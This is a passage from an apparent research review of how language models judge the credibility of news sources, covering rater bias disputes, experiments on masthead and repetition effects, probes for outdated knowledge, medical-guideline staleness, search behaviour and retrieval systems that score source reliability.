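American conservatives have called Wikipedia's list politically biased, especially since editors deprecated several pro-Trump outlets in 2019. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, called it a blacklist in 2025. Editors have also deprecated Occupy Democrats and rate AlterNet and The Canary, two left-wing sites, as generally unreliable, but these examples don't prove that they apply the same standard to both sides.

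Media Bias Fact Check's *About This Data* counts 1,231 low-credibility sources on the right and 527 on the left. That gap could reflect harsher ratings of the right or a real difference in accuracy. Complexity Science Hub, where several of the NewsGuard study's authors work, reports that they found no bias against conservative outlets. *Friends as Sensors* cites earlier research in which ordinary people's trust ratings tracked those of professional fact-checkers.

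A more direct test would compare outlets with the same score. If right-leaning sites with 60 points got 90% of checked claims right and left-leaning ones got 80%, the raters would be demanding more accuracy from the right. The people choosing the claims would have to work without knowing which outlet published them.

Wikipedia editors also disputed the reliability of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In June 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia downgraded it to generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. Editors still accept it on other forms of antisemitism and on extremism in the United States.

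The Wikipedia administrators who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL had published false information without retracting it, and that it habitually treated criticism of Israel's government as antisemitism. The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. Critics also complain that nobody knows who Wikipedia's editors are or how anyone vets them. The whole discussion is public, however, and the decision is much narrower than headlines about a ban suggested.

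Whether the ADL published false statements is a question about reliability, separate from whether a particular protest is antisemitic, which depends partly on the definition. Editors had criticised the ADL for changing how it classified such protests. An assistant that cites the ADL's count of antisemitic incidents should say what the count includes, and shouldn't compare totals from before and after the change as if they measured the same thing.

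Raters also cover some places much better than others. Microsoft, which offers NewsGuard's ratings to schools, says they cover the sites behind about 95% of the news shared online in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. It adds that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad and may just have a small audience. Media Bias/Fact Check places outlets on a mainly American political scale. Wikipedia's other language editions make their own decisions about sources, and the Persian one relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English-language editors have often deprecated. A local paper like the Courier may have no rating from anyone, and a newspaper that has just changed its name is even less likely to have one.

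### If the rater is captured

Raters can come under political pressure too. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. It also required two merging advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to agree not to steer advertising according to publishers' political views. NewsGuard, which sells its ratings to advertisers, sued the commission in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The commission says it is concerned that advertisers may be colluding against some publishers.

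An investigation is no evidence that NewsGuard's ratings are wrong, or that it has changed them to please anyone. But a rater under pressure could quietly put off downgrading a site with powerful supporters. The rater's published criteria would stay the same, and the site would keep an outdated score. While such pressure lasts, an assistant should give less weight to the fact that a rater hasn't downgraded a site the government favours.

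Outright capture would be easier to detect. If the scores of many pro-government sites rose in the same month, an assistant could check whether the rater's explanations included new evidence, such as published corrections. If not, the assistant should go back to the last ratings from before the change and trust them less as they age. It should also compare some of the sites' recent claims with court records and other documents that don't depend on any rater.

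Using several raters also helps. Suppose three raters give a sound newspaper 80, 82 and 85 points, and a fourth, captured rater gives it 20. The average is about 67, but the median, halfway between the two middle scores, is 81. Since raters use different scales, an assistant would have to convert the scores before taking the median, for example into each newspaper's rank among the sites that all four rate.

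Taking the median of several ratings does not protect against errors if the raters copy one another, and they are not fully independent. In the 2022 debate on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, one editor supported a ban on Fox News partly because of its new NewsGuard rating. Media Bias/Fact Check relies mainly on fact-checkers who belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, so an error by one of them could affect several ratings. An assistant should count raters who rely on the same fact check as one.

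Raters' reputations can also go out of date. In May 2024 the perennial sources list described Media Bias/Fact Check as generally unreliable because it is self-published and editors had questioned its methods. The editors had last discussed it in 2021. The company introduced a new scoring method in January 2025, so an assistant that dismisses its current ratings because of that listing may be relying on an outdated reputation.

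## Experiments on how models weigh a source's name

Yang and Menczer's early audit measured models' prior beliefs about the credibility of news sites by asking the models to score them. Those scores don't measure how much a source's name affects what a model does with an article, so later researchers kept the content the same and changed the name attached to it.

### The same story under different names

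*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, by Khan and colleagues, tested twelve models from six providers. Each model read two differently worded versions of the same short news story, labelled with different outlets, and chose which version it thought better met journalistic standards. They repeated this for every pairing of outlets and balanced the order. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet about half the time.

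The researchers recorded how often each outlet won and calculated the standard deviation of those percentages, which measures how widely they varied around their average. A model with no preferences scores 0, and one that always follows a single fixed ranking scores about 29. For a set of mostly American outlets, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 29 when it compared only the names and 18 when it could also read the stories, so the text weakened the effect of the name but didn't remove it.

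Smaller models generally had weaker preferences. Later training also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B scored 19 with the stories, while a model that DeepSeek made by training the same base on outputs from its reasoning model R1 scored 4. That training presumably taught the model little about newspapers.

Models can trust a source more on some subjects than on others. When Khan and colleagues attached journal names to research papers, models preferred the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of comparisons for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover all subjects. This is a drawback when models judge a captured outlet such as Origo, whose attacks on opposition politicians deserved much less trust than its football results.

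Many models also ranked outlets similarly whether they saw a name, a web address or a social media handle, but mainly when the forms looked alike. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its X handle, which is close to chance. Its web address caused no such drop. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on resemblance. It could also hurt an honest newsroom that changes its name to something quite different, as MSNBC did.

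The models often assigned a source different prestige depending on whether its age was given as "established in" a certain year or as the equivalent number of years. GPT-4.1 Mini was also inconsistent about follower counts. It tended to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more followers when choosing between articles. These inconsistencies make it hard to predict how a model would respond to a line such as "founded in 1931, sold in 2025".

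Khan and colleagues then used three real articles about each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' labels noticeably changed which articles the models selected. The models selected right-leaning articles more often when they were labelled as coming from a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

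Instructions worked better when they told a model what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. An assistant might respond better to "find out who owns this newspaper now" than to "ignore its reputation". But most Amazon sellers are obscure, so the instruction did not have to overcome a strong bias about them.

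### Invented sources and repeated claims

Preferences among real outlets mix what a model knows about each one with its general attitude to newspapers or governments. To isolate the general attitude, Schuster, Gautam and Markert invented both the sources and the facts in *Whose Facts Win?*. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, buildings, organisations and so on. One pair might give two birth dates for the same invented person. They then asked 13 models which claim was right, first without sources and then with them:

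source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A, as a share of its total for A and B. If P(A) is 50% without sources and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a newspaper, the model's preference for the government on that question is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders because many models favour whatever comes in a certain position.

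The models' combined ranking put governments first, then newspapers, then individuals (private people and social media users). Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a claim with a source to one labelled "No source available".

These newspapers had names such as "The Herald" with a fictional town in front, so no model could have seen their records in training. A model may therefore give an unknown publisher some trust just because its name sounds like a newspaper's. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but note that institutions can be captured. A model that ranks governments first was right to trust the CDC's old page on autism but would be wrong to trust the new one.

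Repeating a claim reversed the models' ranking of the sources. The researchers set one government claim against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. They put each claim in a small table of facts.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Which claim the models favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
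| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points | Government |

The models were influenced much more by how often a claim appeared than by how many people made it. One user's claim that appeared twice had far more influence than two users' joint claim that appeared once. If models treat search results the same way, a few websites that copy the Harwick Courier's article could outweigh the safety regulator's notice.

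Telling the models that repetition shouldn't affect their choice helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept an unchanged copy as the "teacher" and adjusted the "student" to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher, student; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student; repetition for the student only)

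where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student when a repeated claim moves it away from the answer the teacher gave without repetition. A final round of training used only the first term.

The training examples involved newspapers and private people, and the test used governments and social media. When an unsourced claim competed with a government claim, the training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repeating the unsourced claim from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's underlying preference for the government claim fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When government and social media claims competed, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

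This remedy would stop a model from favoring an outdated claim merely because many sites had copied it. It wouldn't correct an outdated reputation, because the student learns to trust each source as much as the teacher does, whether or not the source deserves it.

Schuster and colleagues also checked whether models' stated opinions matched their behaviour. They made 195 comparisons, each for one model and one contrast between sources. In 139, the model, when asked which source was more credible, stated the same preference that its behaviour showed, but more strongly. In 38, it stated a significant preference in the opposite direction. Asking an assistant what it thinks of the Courier is therefore an imperfect way to predict how it will treat the Courier's claims.

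### The masthead against the evidence

Liao and Cao studied mastheads mostly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text. They showed it pictures of the same six neutral articles under the mastheads of eight British and American outlets and asked whether each page came from "a credible, trustworthy news source".

The researchers measured the answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". At 0 the two answers are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. The New York Times averaged +6.32 and the National Enquirer −4.59, a range of 10.91. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, those averages correspond to a 99.8% chance of "Yes" for the Times and a 1% chance for the Enquirer.

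The size of the range depends heavily on how the question is worded, since four other wordings gave ranges between 3.3 and 4.6. The order of the outlets is more informative. It had a rank correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, though with only eight outlets the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.26 to 1. Screenshots of seven real news sites gave nearly the same order as the artificial pages.

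To compare the effect of the source's name with that of the content, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article, both with the same facts. One attributed its claims to named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The table gives the average log-odds, with the corresponding chance of "Yes" in brackets.

| Masthead | Well-sourced version | Version with warning signs |
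| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly rated outlets | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Poorly rated outlets | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

Changing the publication's name moved the model's credibility rating by about 5.8 points, and changing the writing moved it by a little over 3. The model could tell the two versions of the writing apart, since it answered almost entirely from the text when asked whether an article cited specific sources. But it gave the text less weight than the name when judging credibility.

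Liao and Cao regard this as a failure, but they asked about the news source, not about whether the article was true, so a model that answers mainly from the outlet's name is arguably doing what they asked. Khan and colleagues provide better evidence that a name can outweigh content, because swapping the labels changed which article a model selected. Schuster and colleagues show that the type of source also affects which facts a model accepts, but the two claims in their experiment were equally plausible, so it didn't test a name against strong evidence.

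Liao and Cao repeated their comparison on seven models. The masthead outweighed the writing in five, and the web address alone did in four when the page had no recognisable masthead. A byline never outweighed the writing, even when it named the Watergate reporter Bob Woodward instead of "a contributor".

A model that judges articles by the newspaper's name and mostly ignores bylines can misjudge a newspaper that has lost its staff. It would have kept trusting Index after the journalists moved to Telex. However, the experiment tested only one famous byline, and a model might respond differently to a page explaining that a whole newsroom had moved.

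In one family of models, InternVL3, larger versions relied more on web addresses. In the smallest version (2 billion parameters), the address had about a quarter as much influence as the writing, compared with about three times as much in the largest (14 billion). A bigger model may know more about who used to run a site, which would make it easier for someone who buys the old address to mislead the model.

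Liao and Cao also looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find where it forms this judgment. They copied the model's internal values for one outlet's masthead into its processing of another's, one layer at a time. Copying had almost no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 19 of 28 it increasingly moved the answer towards the first outlet's score. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks such values into simpler components, and found one component that was active for poorly rated outlets.

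Steering the model by adding that component while it read highly rated mastheads reduced the masthead's effect on articles with warning signs by 41%, from 5.79 points to 3.44. The average verdict on those articles under a highly rated masthead fell from +1.58 to −0.76, so "No" became more likely than "Yes". The model kept three quarters of its sensitivity to the writing. Instructing the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet instead reduced the masthead's effect by 89%.

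It is unclear why an instruction worked so well here and so poorly for Khan and colleagues. Liao and Cao tested it on one model, with articles that differed plainly in sourcing. Khan and colleagues used real articles, and part of the skew they measured came from the text, so it would have remained if a model had ignored the labels.

Neither steering nor the instruction distinguishes an outdated reputation from a current one. Liao and Cao acknowledge that steering weakens trust in outlets generally and doesn't correct any particular outlet's score. An assistant that used it would trust both the Courier and Reuters less.

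### Agreement with professional raters

Loru, Nudo and colleagues also checked the six models against Media Bias/Fact Check in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), the published version of their comparison with NewsGuard. The models often matched its verdict on over 90% of the sites of high or low credibility. They were less consistent about medium-credibility sites. GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of these unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more evenly split.

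A newspaper in slow decline may spend years in that middle group. Some models might then abruptly reclassify it from reliable to unreliable, when they should trust it only slightly less.

The models rated right-leaning sites more harshly, even though the researchers sampled 40 sites from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating. Loru and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training text rather than partisan preference. Extremist language and misinformation often appear together there, they suggest, which leads models to give lower ratings to legitimate right-leaning journalism that shares some of the same vocabulary.

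The models' explanations fit that account. When asked which words on a homepage had determined their judgement, they often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often listed "local news" for reliable ones, which would have favoured the fake Ashland Daily Tidings.

In another experiment, 50 Italian volunteers and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash judged news sites by the same procedure. The system ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, while the volunteers seldom chose it and often put it last. Both looked only at a site's homepage and up to two articles, which is enough to see whether the site names its owner but probably not whether the owner is new.

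In an earlier version of the study, Loru and colleagues gave models a web search tool and told them not to use prior knowledge of the outlets. Gemini used the tool for 23% of 71 sites and GPT for 20%. The instructions described searching as a fallback, so the models may search more often if encouraged. Still, a model that judges a site only from the site's own pages will usually miss a sale that the site doesn't mention.

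### Would the trust pass to a new owner?

These results suggest that a model would keep trusting an outlet after the outlet was sold. Its trust depends on the outlet's name and little on who wrote the article, and a web address alone can trigger that trust. But none of the four studies changed the date on an article or told a model that the outlet had been sold. Two searches of research preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that did either. It is therefore a likely inference, not a direct finding, that models carry old trust over to new owners.

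If the inference is correct, it affects a large share of the press. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) traced the owners of 1,364 American outlets from January 2015 to September 2026 and found that 667 of them, or 49%, changed hands at least once. At a constant rate, about 6% of the outlets that had not yet changed hands would have done so each year.

Models also seem to know few of the facts that would alert them to a change in an outlet. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) gave eight models the names of 200 outlets and asked for a short background summary of each. The models reproduced only 24% to 29% of the facts in Media Bias/Fact Check's descriptions, which cover history, ownership and failed fact checks, among other things. Some of the gap is due to the summaries being short, but a model may well have a firm opinion of a newspaper without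 knowing who owned it when.

Supplying documents about the outlets raised those figures by about three points at most. The researchers also told the models to keep existing points when they added new evidence. This prevents the loss of useful facts, but a former owner could stay in the summary next to the current one.

Several experiments from late 2026 stated a source's past accuracy in the prompt, which indirectly tests whether a model that learns of a source's decline will act on it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), however, a Gemma model and a Qwen model still moved towards the answer of a predictor with a stated accuracy of 0%. They should have moved away from that answer, because a predictor that is always wrong must be wrong about it.

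*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested separately whether models recognise the better source and whether they rely on it. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record at least 99% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records changed their choices by at most four percentage points. Other models that recognised the better source equally well relied on it much more. So an assistant could correctly report that the Courier has declined and still repeat its claim about the pressure cooker.

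Fame may be part of the problem. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could barely distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied on popularity about twice as much as on reliability. Their test, described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), attached altered answers to real news outlets. Liao and Cao's correlation of 0.88 comes from eight famous outlets as different as the New York Times and the National Enquirer, which are easier to tell apart than two regional papers, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this finding. A sale doesn't make a newspaper less famous, so trust based on fame would persist even if the sale ruined its reporting.

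The age of the models is another reason for caution. None of those in the four main studies is current as of December 2026.

| Study | Models tested | Age of the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several small open models | Knowledge cutoffs from December 2023 to January 2025 |
| Schuster and colleagues | 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters | From 2024 and 2025 |
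| Liao and Cao | Seven models that read images, with 2 to 14 billion parameters | From 2024 and 2025 |
| Loru and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick | From 2024 and 2025 |

Preferences for names grew with model size in these experiments, so the much larger models now in use might have stronger ones. But recent models can also make good use of dates. *What Counts as Evidence?* varied the times of conflicting reports separately from their order in the prompt. Changing the times shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 percentage points, while changing the order had almost no effect. Such a model might also respond to a dated notice of a newspaper's sale, but it would have to infer what the sale means for the newspaper's reliability.

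### The case for trusting names

Liao and Cao's own articles provide a good argument for their view that most of the prior is warranted. The well-sourced versions differed from the others only in features that anyone can invent, such as named attributions and references to records. The instruction to ignore the outlet more than doubled the effect of those features, from 3.3 points to 8.0. A model that followed that instruction would be easier to fool with a story full of invented details, like the one about the 47 closed newspapers.

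People also find it difficult to judge a site without knowing its reputation. In the Italian experiment, the volunteers' verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. The Gemini system recognised all the unreliable sites but also rejected many reliable ones.

The two-state model also supports keeping the prior in most cases. At the training cutoff, a good newspaper deserves a confidence of 0.94, and an unknown local site with a trust of 0.40 deserves 0.80. Two years later, the newspaper deserves 0.92 if it has kept its owner, so an AI model that ignored names and gave it 0.80 would be 12 points too low. If the newspaper was sold in the second year, it deserves 0.88, and an AI model that still gave it 0.94 would be only six points too high.

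The argument fails for a revived domain. The stranger who now runs the Courier's old domain deserves a confidence of 0.80 at most, so 0.94 is at least 14 points too high. A model that can't tell a revived domain from an ordinary sale will make its largest error on the revived domain, where only the newspaper's name remains.

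## Can a model tell that its knowledge has expired?

A model's confidence in an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is out of date. A model that has read thousands of pages about a family that owns a newspaper will confidently name that family as the owner, even after a sale that none of those pages mentions, because the sale changes nothing inside the model.

Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that based its guidance on older, less protective thresholds and expressed no doubt that they were current. Asking a model when its knowledge ends doesn't solve the problem, because some models give a date that is too early and also invent events from well after their training period.

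Developers can correct single facts by hand. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a later knowledge cutoff. Developers can't write such a line for every newspaper that changes owners, so an assistant needs a way to tell which of its beliefs to check.

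### A probe for outdated facts

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a better signal in models' internal activity. They used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to build 3,511 questions about who owned a company, led a government, chaired an organisation or coached a team. The questions covered 1,342 facts, and each asked about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. The researchers generally counted a fact as changed for a model if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026.

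As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of a few thousand numbers. The researchers recorded this list at the start of the model's answer and trained a linear probe on it. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the fact has changed if the total is above zero. They set the weights using 80% of the facts and tested the probe on the other 20%, so it couldn't score well by memorising which facts had changed.

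The probe's score is the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher total than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. At first the six models' probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a probe could do well just by detecting late years in the questions. For a model with a 2023 cutoff, a question about 2025 may concern a changed fact, but a question about 2015 can't. When the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff year, the scores fell to between 0.80 and 0.93.

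On those same questions, methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or error averaged only 0.49 to 0.56. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. It fails here because a model can name the same former owner every time. Another measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. At a typical threshold, it missed 55% of the answers that named an owner or office-holder from before the cutoff. The model was more confident in 31% of those outdated answers than in its median correct answer.

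A model can't know about events from after its training text ends. The probe presumably picks up signs that a change was likely, such as a coach's poor results or a prime minister's approaching end of term. Elbadry and colleagues did not establish where the signal comes from, but they compared the probe with a rule that uses only how often a fact changed before the cutoff:

chance of a change = 1 − e^(−changes per year × years since the cutoff)

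If a newspaper changed owners twice in the 20 years before the cutoff, it averaged 0.1 changes per year. Two years after the cutoff, the rule gives a 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, chance that it has changed owners again. On facts with at least one earlier change, this rule scored 0.71, better than any of the confidence methods. The probe scored 0.91 on the same facts, so it must use more information than the usual rate of change.

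The researchers also gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score at least 97.5% of the time. This suggests that the signal depends on what each model learned. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own list of changed facts, which could account for part of the difference.

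To see whether the signal would be useful, they simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers.

| How the system chose which answers to check | Outdated facts found | Found among facts with no change before the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Uncertainty about the first word | 45% | 44% |
| How often the fact had changed before | 49% | 20% |
| The probe | 63% | 48% |

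A probe trained the same way to detect wrong answers, rather than changed facts, found only 29%. The simulated checks always returned the right answer, so a real search system would correct fewer errors.

The last column covers facts like the ownership of a newspaper that has belonged to the same family for generations, as the Wall Street Journal had before 2007. For these facts, the probe was hardly better than ordinary uncertainty.

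The six models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their cutoffs ranged from September 2022 to June 2024. Nobody has shown that the result holds for the much larger models of late 2026. Only someone with access to a model's internal values can use a probe, which rules out most companies that rent a model from its developer. Training a probe also requires examples of facts that changed after the cutoff, and these are scarce when a model is new. Knowing the exact cutoff matters less. In a larger test with 18 kinds of fact, the average score fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 when the researchers assumed they knew the cutoff only to within a year.

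### Medical guidelines that changed

Finding an outdated belief helps only if the model then uses the new information. Medical guidelines are a good test of this because professional societies publish them in dated versions, which researchers can compare.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identified 721 clear differences between old and current guidelines. The researchers turned each into a multiple-choice question whose options were the current advice, the old advice, two other plausible answers and "I don't know". With no documents to consult, GPT-5 chose the old advice 15% of the time, GPT-4.1 17% and the small model Llama 3.2 3B 27%. GPT-4o chose it only 8% of the time, but answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.

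Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because new advice appears less often in training text than established guidelines, which authors have been citing for years.

The models were also poor at identifying when advice had changed. The researchers asked them whether the old and new advice was correct in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at about the right time in fewer than 4% of cases. An assistant that relied on its memory to rate a source as "reliable until 2019", for example, would probably make similar mistakes.

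One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the system found the right guideline along with other web pages, and the researchers attribute the wrong answer to conflicts between these sources. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which an outdated document overrides an answer that the model already had right.

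In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models new evidence directly, so the models didn't have to search for it. Starting from Guan and colleagues' collection of guidelines, they built a set of 1,709 medical recommendations that had changed. A model received the topic alone, the topic and the old recommendation, or the topic, the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 then graded the meaning of the answers that models gave when they had the new evidence.

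| Model | Reflected the change | Medically correct | Included the whole change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 tested | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice in 5.9% of its answers when it was shown the new advice. In Guan and colleagues' test, which gave it no evidence, it chose the old advice 17.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tests used different questions and formats, but it suggests that models give outdated advice much less often when they are shown the new advice.

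The more common failure was to leave out part of the change, such as a condition on which patients should receive a treatment. Telling Qwen3-4B to give priority to the new evidence reduced outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, but made no clear difference to how many answers included the whole change. Two doctors who reviewed 300 answers judged 144 of them incomplete, and 61 of those were also medically wrong.

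An assistant could misjudge the Harwick Courier in two ways. It might not know about the sale, which a search could fix. Or it might find out about the sale and still trust the paper as much as before, in which case more searching would not help.

Models may be especially likely to keep outdated judgments about sources. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when a guideline changed only the strength or certainty of its advice, compared with 3.0% when it added new advice. News that a paper has become somewhat less reliable is more like a change in certainty, since it rarely shows that any particular claim is false.

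### What carries over to newspapers

Ownership is the most direct link to this research because it was one of the four kinds of fact in Elbadry and colleagues' main test. It was also the hardest of the four to judge. On facts that had changed before, the probe scored 0.81 for ownership and 0.93 for heads of government.

Local newspapers would probably be harder still. The researchers counted how often the people and organisations in each fact appeared near dates or words such as "former" in a large public text collection. The probe scored 0.95 on the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 on the quarter with the fewest. Few web pages record when a regional paper was sold, so most facts about who owns these papers would fall into the quarter with the fewest mentions.

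A new editor's appointment also has a date. When the researchers trained the probe on 17 kinds of fact and tested it on an 18th, it still averaged 0.82. A probe might therefore flag a likely change of editor even if its training included no facts about newspapers.

A decline in standards has no official date, so researchers have no obvious labels to train a probe on. They could use ratings that date the decline, such as Wikipedia's entry for Fox News, but editors settled that date years later and still disagreed about the evidence. The date the editors changed the rating would be a worse label because it records when they decided, not when the reporting declined.

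The probe also isn't designed to find changes from before the cutoff that the model failed to learn. For example, Sharp owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, but Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022, gave Toshiba as the owner. The owner hadn't changed since the cutoff, so the correct probe score is low. Across all the questions, Gemma 2 9B gave outdated names 545 times for facts that hadn't changed since its cutoff and 127 times for facts that had. Some of the 545 were probably mix-ups about earlier years.

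This gap is serious for reputations because decades of praise for a newspaper can outweigh the few articles about its sale shortly before the cutoff. An assistant that relied on the probe alone would have no reason to check that newspaper.

### When to look up a source

Assistants already decide when to search, but they base the decision mainly on the user's question. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested this with 200 questions about news from after the models' cutoffs and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions.

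Part of this success came from the wording of the questions. The two models searched 98% to 99% of the time when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent", and 77% to 82% of the time when it didn't. A newspaper's name in a list of search results contains no such cue. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, and often answered that it had too little information instead of using its search tool.

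Products also differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Instructions account for some of the variation. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. More searching didn't reliably improve the answers. On the prompts where Claude chose to search, its answers scored 3.29 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.41 when the researchers turned search off.

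Telling an assistant to search more is therefore a poor way to make it check its sources. Once the search results arrive, it would do better to decide separately whether to look up each source its answer depends on. A probe score could help with that decision. A developer without access to the model's internal values could use the rule based on past sales instead.

The two-state model gives a rough idea of how much this would help. Suppose 1,000 newspapers were sound at the cutoff. A year later, 100 have been sold and 20 of those have declined, while another 30 have declined without a sale. If the assistant looks up the owners of 200 papers, and the signal is as good as the probe was in the simulation, it finds 63 of the 100 sales. About 13 of those 63 papers have declined. Even if it looked up all 1,000 owners, it would find a sale at only 20 of the 50 papers that declined, so each lookup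 should also cover staff cuts and recent errors.

The assistant should also consider how much harm a mistake would do. If a false reassurance about a pressure cooker is 1,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of a lookup, the lookup is worthwhile when it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing that mistake. The Courier's claim easily justifies a lookup, especially since the regulator's notice contradicts it, though the newspaper's football results usually wouldn't.

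A high probe score, like a sudden change in coverage, is a reason to check a newspaper, but not to trust it less before checking. In this example, four in five of the newspapers that were sold are still as good as they were. Looking a newspaper up can also show that it has improved, or that nothing has changed, which is a reason to trust it slightly more.

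## Retrieval systems that score their sources

Looking up a newspaper helps only if the assistant then adjusts how much it relies on it. It can do this during retrieval, when the system selects the documents the model will read. A standard RAG system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, measures how similar those lists are, and gives the model the closest matches. It ignores who published them, so a false article ranks above a true one if it matches the question slightly better.

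Several recent designs add a reliability score. Where that score comes from determines whether it can keep up when a source changes.

### Cross-checking sources against one another

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object to scoring documents by their source's reputation, because reputation doesn't necessarily match reliability and obscure sources have none. Their system, RA-RAG, estimates reliability from what the sources publish. To answer a question, it does the following:

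1. It searches each source's documents separately, and a model writes one answer per source.
2. It replaces an answer with "I don't know" if that source's documents don't support it.
3. It groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the weights of the sources behind each group, and picks the group with the highest total.

The system works out the weights in advance, using test questions generated from the sources' own documents. Every source starts with a weight of 1. After a vote on each test question, the system calculates

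reliability = answers that match the winning answer / all answers except "I don't know"

weight = (number of sources × reliability) − 1

The system then repeats the vote with the new weights, updating them each time until they stabilize. This is a form of truth discovery, so it doesn't need a set of known correct answers.

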